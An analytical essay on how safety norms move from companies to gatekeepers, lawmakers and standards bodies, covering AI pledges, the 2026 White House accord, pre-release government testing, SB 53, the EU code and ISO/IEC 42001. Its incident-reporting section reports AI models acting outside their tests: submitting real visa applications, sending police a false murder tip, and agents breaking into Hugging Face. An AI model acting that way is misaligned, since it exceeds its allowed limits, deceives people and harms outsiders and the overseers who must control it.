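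Cloud companies put up with this because they want federal contracts. Authorisation can take more than a year and cost millions of dollars, which favours large providers. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 15 of 24 agencies didn't always use FedRAMP, despite the government's own rule, and that one of them was using 90 cloud services that had not been through it. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022, and since 2025 FedRAMP has been replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks.

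Authorisation doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2023 hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud, which had FedRAMP authorisation. A government review board blamed a series of avoidable failures at Microsoft and recommended changes to FedRAMP, including special reviews after serious incidents. Microsoft remained one of the government's main suppliers. Refusing a product is harder for a buyer that depends on it than dropping a certificate authority is for a browser maker, which can carry on as before.

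### What AI companies have promised

Public pledges are easier to obtain than certificates or contracts because they need no assessor or enforcement system. Governments have collected five prominent sets of pledges from AI companies since 2023.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven, later 16 | Test models before release, including with outsiders; protect unreleased models from theft; let users know when content comes from AI | None |
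| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or release a model if its risks can't be kept below the company's own limits | Frameworks due by February 2025 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | Dates added in December 2026 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten, with six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
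| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft | Ten principles, including human control and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" | None reported |

A broken pledge can hurt a company's reputation with customers, recruits and politicians. In the United States it can also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise may count as deception. But the pledge has to be definite enough to break. If a company promises outside testing only where "appropriate", it can always skip the testing and say it was not appropriate.

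The Seoul commitments were unusually easy to check because companies pledged to produce a document by a set date. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve frameworks, though 20 companies had signed. That is still far more than the few that existed before Seoul. The pledge to stop if risks became too great is much harder to verify, since each company sets its own limits. Researchers who scored companies on the 2023 commitments found that some had kept far more than others.

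The Paris Call shows how a pledge can become weaker when it has to suit many signatories. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it has no common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out. The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the text. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it is unclear whether the principles bind the signatories.

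### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frontier safety frameworks, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking in the two-page text. Staff run controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to get into computer systems it should not access. A separate internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Banks use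 a similar arrangement, in which the people who take a risk are not the only ones who judge it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new legal requirement, though its text allows that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised them before. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom researchers need, including for safety research.

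The signatories gave no dates in September. On 3 December, after a meeting with the White House's AI task force, they promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the board committee was weaker. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

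These dates are an improvement because they make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. But Stan reported that the audits have no deadline, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The companies will also write the minimum standards that the auditors are likely to use. According to LaCasse, there is no known penalty for missing a deadline. Signs that the accord is working would include the auditors' names in January, followed by an audit date, a list of the systems the auditors may inspect and a public account of what they found.

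### Voluntary testing that is hard to refuse

The US government has put more pressure on developers through its handling of new models than through the accord. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. National security agencies build secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to "trusted partners", organisations chosen to receive it ahead of the public.

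A developer can legally decline to take part. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order could become a workable system but criticised the decision to leave it voluntary. About a week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that halted foreigners' use of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic then withdrew both models altogether until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

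After that, a developer that refused to share a model had to consider that the government might pull it from the market after launch, when customers were already using it. Thirty days of testing seems a small burden by comparison. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The description fits how developers now have to behave, though it rests on a few cases. Under a legal licence, a company would at least know what it had to do to keep it.

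Developers and the public don't have that certainty. Conner noted in October that the government had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered or whether a developer could also share them with foreign governments. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, had reported in August that many details were confidential. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order gives officials very wide discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and court review. Browser makers are also powerful, but they publish the rules that certificate authorities must follow and publicly explain why they have dropped one.

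Some secrecy is justified, for the same reasons that an industry body should keep its current test questions private. The harder problem is that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges the models against it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests borrowing from FedRAMP. Government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, would assess the tests and models, and the agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the currently missing criteria for trusted partners. An outside assessor would add time but might catch a mistake before it kept a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one through.

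Political control is another concern. Commerce's testing centre, renamed CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence", is supposed to be independent. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Developers and the public might then wonder whether a company's good or poor relationship with the president could affect its test results.

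### Did incident reporting become mandatory?

In early October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had acted outside their tests. One was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The department counted 20 such applications, one in May and 19 in August, and processed none of them. In July another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

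Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded on 9 October with a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full text. The statement cites no law and sets no deadline in days, no threshold for what counts as an incident and no penalty. The task force refers to the companies' September agreement, but none of that agreement's four layers deals with reporting incidents to the government.

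The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported the task force's first meeting on 16 October. That same week NIST, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Its first line calls the ten practices "voluntary", and the ninth is "Notify Government". So the guidance tells companies how to report but lets them decide whether to do so.

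The guidance is still useful because it gives companies a common definition of a control incident. One happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around the limits its operator set. The visa applications appear to qualify. The agencies don't count attacks that trick an agent with hidden instructions, since somebody did direct the agent. They also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that collecting near misses will show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, as it has in other industries.

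Hoefer also notes that companies have a reason to keep quiet, because a good report explains what engineers knew and when, which is useful to a regulator or someone suing the company. On 12 November the task force tried to reduce that fear by recommending that federal agencies limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for 12 months or longer, so that AI companies would report them, according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, describes the relief differently, as protection for companies that have been harmed by AI-driven attacks and report in good faith. In both accounts companies are rewarded for reporting, which Newsroom America calls voluntary.

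Incident reporting therefore didn't become mandatory under US federal law in October, despite what the task force said. Some places do legally require reporting, but their rules have limited reach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules didn't require an independent investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless been publishing accounts of such incidents. A company that hides one now risks angering the officials who can order its models off the market, though this pressure works only if somebody finds out.

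### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI

Cloud providers could act as gatekeepers, because training and running a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance, but no cloud provider is publicly known to have refused to serve an AI developer because of poor safety testing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose a large customer and damage its own investment by refusing service. Google also has its own data centres for training its models, which no outside supplier could switch off.

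Large buyers have not always demanded more caution. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to label it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. FedRAMP now gives priority to some AI services, but it checks whether the service keeps government data safe, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Private customers can ask for safety evidence, but none has the buying power that lets a large retailer insist on a certificate.

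Insurers could refuse to cover a developer, or charge it more, unless it took certain precautions. So far, many have excluded AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding claims involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, instead combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This could help with common failures, such as an agent giving customers false information. It is much less likely to work for catastrophes, because insurers have no past losses on which to base a price, and a single disaster could exceed what any of them could pay.

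The federal government is the only candidate that has clearly acted as a gatekeeper for the most advanced models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Its power also has a technical limit. An order achieves little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and American officials can't order their developers to wait 30 days.

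A government gatekeeper could still adopt some of the browser makers' practices without waiting for Congress. It could publish the rule before enforcing it and require a public report after each failure. Unless the danger is immediate, it could give customers time to move, as Google did for Symantec's customers. It could also publish its reasons for withdrawing a model, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so that a developer could tell a safety decision from a political one.

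## Passing a norm to lawmakers and formal standards bodies

A browser maker or a government buyer can make companies follow a norm, but it can later change its mind. People who want a norm to last longer usually ask a standards body to adopt it or a legislature to write it into law. After that, someone other than the original authors decides its content.

### How long three handovers took

Norms for web encryption, cloud computing and robots.txt were all passed to lawmakers or formal standards bodies. Robots.txt is a file that website owners use to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone.

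Netscape built Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the first protocol to encrypt web traffic on a large scale. *SSL Version 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1995) described its third version, and *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999) turned that into an IETF standard. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) settled the vocabulary of cloud computing, and ISO (2015) published ISO/IEC 27017, the code of practice for cloud security. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) is the formal version of robots.txt.

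| Practice | In use from | Formal document | Gap | Source for the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL | 1995 | RFC 2246 (TLS 1.0), January 1999 | About 4 years | Dierks and Allen |
| Amazon's cloud services | 2006 | NIST definition, September 2011 | About 5 years | Mell and Grance |
| Amazon's cloud services | 2006 | ISO/IEC 27017, December 2015 | Over 9 years | ISO |
| robots.txt | 1994 | RFC 9309, September 2022 | 28 years | Koster and colleagues |

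Both IETF documents entered the standards track as Proposed Standards, a stage that usually doesn't require a working program. Companies have published frontier safety frameworks since September 2023, so by this measure a formal standard for them would not yet be unusually late.

### What changed at each handover

Netscape gave up control of SSL partly because Microsoft had released its own variant. To avoid a split, the two companies agreed to support a single protocol written by the IETF. The IETF made modest changes to SSL and renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS). One change, according to O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities*, was HMAC, a new method of checking that nobody has altered a message. The IETF described the differences as "not dramatic", but they were large enough that a program using only TLS could not talk to one using only SSL 3.0.

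Barbara Fox of Microsoft thought that handing SSL to the IETF had stopped the protocol's development. In *Internet TAO*, Fox (2002) describes an unwritten agreement that once the IETF adopts a protocol, companies make all later versions through the IETF. This protects users from sudden changes, but no company can then get ahead of its rivals by improving the protocol alone. Fox wrote that Netscape had lost its incentive to develop SSL and that the specification had been frozen since 1996. For example, SSL let customers prove their identity with certificates, but websites still relied on passwords because certificates for everyone would have cost too much.

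Fox's argument is more credible because a revived SSL would have competed with Microsoft's own login service, Passport. Netscape's business was also declining, which would have slowed its work on SSL anyway. The IETF did not publish the next full version, TLS 1.1, until 2006.

In cloud computing, NIST began by defining terms. Its definition went through 15 drafts, the first in November 2009 according to FedScoop's *NIST Defines Cloud Computing*. It let buyers tell whether a seller was offering finished software, a platform for running their own programs, or bare servers and storage. NIST (2011) did not intend to "prescribe or constrain" how anyone ran a service, so the definition gave customers no security advice.

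ISO/IEC 27017 adds security guidance for the cloud to a general standard on information security. ISO (2026) published a second edition in July, after starting work on it in 2022. *ISO/IEC 27017*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, explains that the new edition adds four cloud controls to the general standard's 93. Two of the four cover how provider and customer divide duties, which AWS had been setting out publicly for years. The committee had therefore mostly written down, as a neutral body, what sellers already did. IsecT complains that the text is still written for one provider dealing with one customer, when many services depend on a chain of suppliers. A copy of the standard costs 196 Swiss francs, while AWS's guidance is free.

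Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a set of slides for an IETF workshop. The IETF version mainly settled questions that the original had left open. Under that version, a crawler may visit every page of a site that has no robots.txt file. If the site's server is failing, the crawler must assume that every page is off limits. A crawler should fetch a fresh copy of the file at least once a day.

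Three of the four people who wrote the IETF version worked at Google, which runs one of the largest crawlers. A June draft, *REP* (2022), listed rules that crawlers "are expected to obey", but Koster and colleagues used the softer "are requested to honor" in the text published that September. Both versions warn that the rules don't control access to a site.

### Formal status did not make crawlers obey

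OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the IETF published its robots.txt standard, and AI companies' demand for web pages soon grew. Many website owners responded by restricting AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues that found these restrictions rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024 and most often targeted OpenAI's crawlers.

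TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3 percent of their requests in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday gave TollBit's figure for the end of 2025 as 30 percent, but Wired gave it as 13 percent, so it is unclear whether the problem kept growing. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 but uses a different measure, the share of AI page-fetching agents that reached forbidden pages on European sites. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

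Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a more controlled test by putting different robots.txt files on their own servers and recording how bots responded. Bots complied most often with a request to slow down and least often with a ban on the whole site. Behaviour varied widely between bots, and those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI made notable efforts to comply. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites two other studies. One found that major AI crawlers generally respect the file. The other found moderate compliance and attributed part of the non-compliance to spoofing, in which a bot falsely identifies itself as a better-known one.

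Nobody appears to have run the same test on AI crawlers before 2022, so the standard may have improved their behaviour a little. But website owners still cannot rely on it, because the IETF has no way to enforce it. Browser makers, by contrast, can make a certificate authority's product useless. Companies that carry websites' traffic, such as Cloudflare, are better placed than the IETF to enforce the standard, because they can block a crawler before it reaches the site.

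Cloudflare has also begun adding a line to its customers' robots.txt files that separates permission for search from permission for AI training. The IETF standard, which came 28 years after robots.txt was introduced, cannot express that difference, so companies are already extending it informally.

### California writes the template into law

In AI, lawmakers adopted company safety frameworks before any standards body did. On 29 September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

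The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, explain how they use recognised standards and industry best practice, and follow the framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

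SB 53 therefore turns a company's promise into a legal duty but largely lets the company decide what to promise. If a developer wrote that it would not release a model above a certain threshold and then released one, California could penalise it. If it first removed the threshold and published its reasons, it would probably be within the law. This makes the norm easy to revise, but it gives companies a reason to promise little.

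In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to the law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design. They argue that governments risk locking in bad methods if they regulate early and leaving the public exposed if they regulate late. Under SB 53, companies choose their methods and disclose their evidence, which officials can check and which gives them better grounds for later laws.

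Singer and colleagues concede that California needs stronger independent testing and fuller reports of serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in supports the second point, because it fell below the state's reporting threshold. Several people who worked on the guide have since changed jobs. One went to the state office that receives the incident reports, another went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. These moves show how few people know this subject well, and how easily the people who interpret a rule can end up working for the companies it covers.

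New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department go well beyond disclosure.

### Europe's code stands in for missing standards

The EU took a different approach in its AI Act of 2024, which sets out duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed the April 2025 deadline.

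The EU then postponed the duties themselves. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The first group, originally due to comply in August 2026, gained 16 months. Companies complained, fairly, that they could not follow rules whose details nobody had written. But when a legislature ties a duty to a standard, the people writing the standard, including the companies that will have to follow it, gain some control over when the duty begins.

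The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, with no harmonised standard to explain them. The Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these.

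Much of the safety chapter resembles the companies' own policies. It calls for developers to write a safety framework, set levels of acceptable risk, test their models, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53, it also specifies which dangers companies must cover, including harmful manipulation. That may explain why OpenAI discusses manipulation in its document for regulators and not in its main framework.

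Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Most leading Western developers did, but xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but the authorities don't presume that a company following it complies. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

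### What fifty experts thought formal bodies could do

Roberts and Ziosi wanted to know which parts of AI governance the formal bodies could handle. There is little public data on who drafts standards and none on who follows them, so they asked 50 insiders. To guard against the bias of committee members, they chose people with different positions, including members of formal committees, people in rival consortia, and officials and companies that use the standards. One critic said that to some committee members "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

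The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers could follow up on unexpected answers. Roberts and Ziosi mostly report what "interviewees" or "some participants" said without saying how many. The study is therefore good evidence of which problems exist but weak evidence of how common each view is.

The experts agreed that the formal bodies have a strong reputation and careful procedures, and described four obstacles:

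- **Companies have little reason to adopt the standards.** People also felt overwhelmed by the amount of overlapping guidance.
- **Some questions are about values.** One American test for discrimination asks whether a group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the most favoured group's. If an employer hires half of the men who apply, it should hire at least 40 percent of the women. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.
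- **Participation is lopsided.** The main AI committee has members from 45 countries, but those from poorer countries often abstain. Each country has one vote, and some large companies place their experts on several national committees to influence more than one.
- **The technology changes too fast for a committee that needs consensus.**

Roberts and Ziosi considered whether newer organisations should replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the internet. They rejected the idea because the formal bodies already have links to the regulators and certifiers who can press companies to adopt safety standards.

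Instead they want the formal bodies to standardize only settled matters and work with partners on the rest. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, while a consortium or government institute would publish and update the test. The formal bodies would first have to build closer relationships with these partners. MLCommons has an official link to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but ties with the government AI institutes that develop tests appear weak.

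Another Oxford study looked at how this might work for frontier safety frameworks. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, the researchers would insert the companies' thresholds into ISO's usual cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. A model that crossed a threshold would automatically trigger a formal review. This would make companies' procedures easier to compare, but ISO's cycle does not determine where the thresholds should be.

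### Private standards or direct regulation

Mueller and Yoo would leave more to private bodies. They argue that private standards should be compared with real regulators rather than ideal ones. Real regulators struggle to hire experts when a new AI researcher with a doctorate can earn up to $800,000 in industry.

AI can change faster than lawmakers can write rules for it. European lawmakers spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have one purpose, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing power. SB 53, California's later safety law, still uses the same threshold.

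Mueller and Yoo also argue that private standards can compete. When Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew frustrated with the IETF's slow debates, he and several browser developers left to form their own consortium. Private standards can also apply across borders without a treaty. The danger is that companies will choose whichever body has the weakest requirements. Mueller and Yoo reply that the public would notice a company that rejected a stricter and more widely supported standard, and that governments might then step in. Relying on the public to notice seems optimistic for safety, since few customers know which standards an AI developer follows. Intervention requires a government that is able and willing to regulate.

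The case for direct regulation starts with people outside the company, many of whom never buy its products, who bear the risk but have little say in how much is acceptable. Mueller and Yoo admit that standards can contain choices about acceptable risk. They calculate that a standards body in which civil-society groups made up 15 percent of the members could in theory declare consensus even if most of those groups objected. They propose requiring consensus within each stakeholder group separately.

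Courts already put some pressure on companies without new laws. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American judges may consult voluntary standards when deciding whether a company was negligent. Following common practice does not always protect a company. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. An AI developer might lose on similar grounds if it skipped an inexpensive test, even if none of its rivals ran it.

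But lawsuits come after the harm, and Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear accident could exceed what any industry can pay. The United States caps nuclear operators' liability at the amount of insurance available, which guarantees some money for victims but does not make an accident less severe. For AI, they propose detailed safety records, and companies whose records a federal body certifies could receive a similar cap. This would be stronger than a voluntary standard, but a cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

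Private bodies are better than governments at writing and updating tests, but only a government can force an unwilling company to run them or to delay a dangerous product. A law that requires testing and names an outside body to maintain the test methods would combine these strengths, as long as the companies being tested don't control that body.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tells a buyer

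ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

An organisation that wants a certificate must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does these things, normally returns every year, and repeats the full audit after three years. The standard also lists suggested controls. The organisation chooses those that fit its risks and must justify leaving out the rest.

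The certificate attests to how an organisation manages AI, not to the safety of any particular model. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a model could help someone make a weapon, and a manager accepts the risk and releases the model. The auditor can check that the developer assessed the risk and that an authorised person made the decision, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit that would make the decision wrong. The certificate also covers only the activities the organisation chose to include in its scope, which might include a customer-service chatbot but not the training of new models.

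Certifying the organisation still makes some sense. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a model would lose its value soon after the developer updated the model, while a company's procedures change more slowly. A buyer should ask for the certificate's exact scope, the list of controls the organisation left out, and the certifier's accreditation. Accreditation matters especially for early certificates, because ISO and IEC published their requirements for bodies that audit against the standard only in July 2025.

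### Choices for whoever hands over a norm

A norm is ready for a formal body when people have used it for some time, separate organisations get the same result from it, and the latest revisions mainly clarify it. Frontier safety thresholds don't meet this test yet, since Anthropic alone changed its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026. The people in charge may have to move earlier if rival versions are starting to cause harm, as Netscape's and Microsoft's protocols threatened to do. Waiting too long also causes problems. For 28 years, nobody formally settled what a crawler should do when a website's server failed.

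They don't have to hand over everything at once. The table suggests a division for AI safety.

| Part of the norm | Where to put it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, such as what counts as an incident | Formal standard | They change slowly, and companies need to share them |
| The duty to publish a framework and report incidents | Law | Companies have reasons to keep quiet |
| Who decides on a release and what they must record | Formal standard | Several companies already do this, and an auditor can check it |
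| Test methods | Industry body or government institute | New models quickly make them obsolete |
| The level of danger that stops a release | Regulator, with technical advisers | The public bears the risk |

The last row is the hardest to carry out, because regulators still lack the evidence to set most of these levels well. Until they have it, they could require each company to state its own limit in terms an outsider can test, which is more than SB 53 requires.

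A norm also needs a maintainer with the money and a reason to keep working on it. SSL lacked one after Netscape lost interest. The original authors can help maintain a norm without keeping control, as the Cloud Security Alliance did when it worked with ISO and IEC on the second edition of ISO/IEC 27017. If a committee maintains the norm, its members should agree on a date for the next revision before they publish.

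Lawmakers have to decide whether to cite a particular edition of a standard or whatever edition is current. A fixed edition is predictable but may soon be obsolete. US federal agencies generally have to cite a fixed edition and change their own rules to adopt a newer one. If a law automatically follows the latest edition, a private committee can change people's legal duties without a vote in the legislature. One compromise is to let a regulator approve each new edition through a short public procedure. Under SB 53, a state agency is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

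The new version should also set a date for retiring the old one. TLS replaced SSL 3.0 in 1999, but browsers and websites kept supporting the old protocol to connect to outdated equipment. In 2014 researchers at Google showed that an attacker could force a browser back to SSL 3.0 and read parts of its encrypted traffic. The IETF formally banned SSL 3.0 the following year, 16 years after publishing its replacement.

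## Judging the quality of a working norm

A norm can become law or a formal standard without anyone having checked whether it works. Someone deciding whether to adopt or trust a norm can ask the same six questions about it, whether it came from volunteers, a company or ISO.

### Six questions

1. Is it specific enough to fail? A reader should be able to describe conduct that would break it. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing "where appropriate" doesn't pass.
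2. Does evidence show that following it reduces harm? The best evidence compares similar organisations that do and don't follow it. Evidence that it changes people's behaviour is weaker but still useful.
3. Are its authors independent of those it binds? People who will have to pay for a precaution have a reason to write an easy rule.
4. Does an outsider check? The outsider needs access to the evidence and an income that doesn't depend on a favourable result.
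5. Does someone revise it on a known schedule? A fixed date keeps a rule from going stale. It also makes a sudden change, just before the rule would have cost its authors something, easier to notice.
6. Does it cover the worst cases? A norm can prevent many small failures and do nothing about the rare disaster.

The scale gives 2 points for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. On the evidence question, a norm scores 2 only if someone has measured a fall in harm against a fair comparison, and 1 if there is evidence that it changes what people do.

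### Three norms scored

The table applies the questions to the CA/Browser Forum's rules for website certificates, AWS's rule that new storage buckets stay private unless the customer removes the block, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in July 2026. The scores illustrate the method, and another careful reader could easily score several of them a point higher or lower.

| Question | Website certificates | Private cloud storage | Anthropic's policy |
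|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to fail | 2. A certificate that lasts 201 days breaks the rule | 2. A new bucket either has the block or doesn't | 1. It names the safeguards, but its lower biological threshold has no baseline |
| Evidence of less harm | 1. Public logs expose false certificates, but nobody has measured the effect on attacks | 1. Defaults change what customers do, but the share of public buckets barely moved | 1. It led to better classifiers, but nobody has measured harm prevented |
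| Independent authors | 1. Browser makers and certificate authorities both vote, and Google is both | 0. AWS decides alone | 0. Anthropic writes and amends it |
| Outside check | 2. Yearly audits and public logs | 2. Anyone can test whether a bucket is open | 1. METR saw confidential evidence on one risk, with Anthropic's consent |
| Known schedule | 1. Cuts in certificate life have dates up to 2029, but other changes come when members vote | 0. AWS changed the default when it chose to | 1. Risk Reports have a timetable, but Anthropic can change the policy at any time |
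| Worst cases | 2. Browser makers can cut off an authority that has lost control | 1. It misses old buckets and thieves with valid passwords | 1. It covers weapons that could kill many people, but only recommends the strongest safeguards |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The scores in each row are more useful than the totals. The totals for AWS's rule and Anthropic's policy differ by only one point, although a failure of the first exposes one customer's files and a failure of the second could kill thousands of people. A norm about catastrophes should score well on outside checks and worst cases, and a 1 on either is a serious weakness.

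The rows also affect each other. AWS wrote its rule alone, but this does little harm because any researcher can look for open buckets, as Continella's team did. Outsiders can't look inside Anthropic without permission, so it matters much more that the company writes its own rules.

Some scores are generous. Google did not fully stop trusting Symantec's certificates until October 2018, so a stricter reader might give the certificate rules a score of only 1 for the worst cases.

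### Does following security advice reduce harm?

None of the three norms scores 2 for evidence, which is typical of security. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) found 374 distinct recommendations in 1,264 documents of online advice. They asked 1,586 ordinary users and 41 security professionals to rate the advice. Most users found most of it at least somewhat clear and possible to follow.

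The professionals had trouble choosing between the recommendations. They rated 89 percent of them as effective and together put 118 among the top five they would give to users, when full agreement would have produced only five. The study measured opinions of the advice, so it can't show which recommendations prevent attacks. It does show that experts keep adding advice and rarely remove any, which leaves users to guess what matters most.

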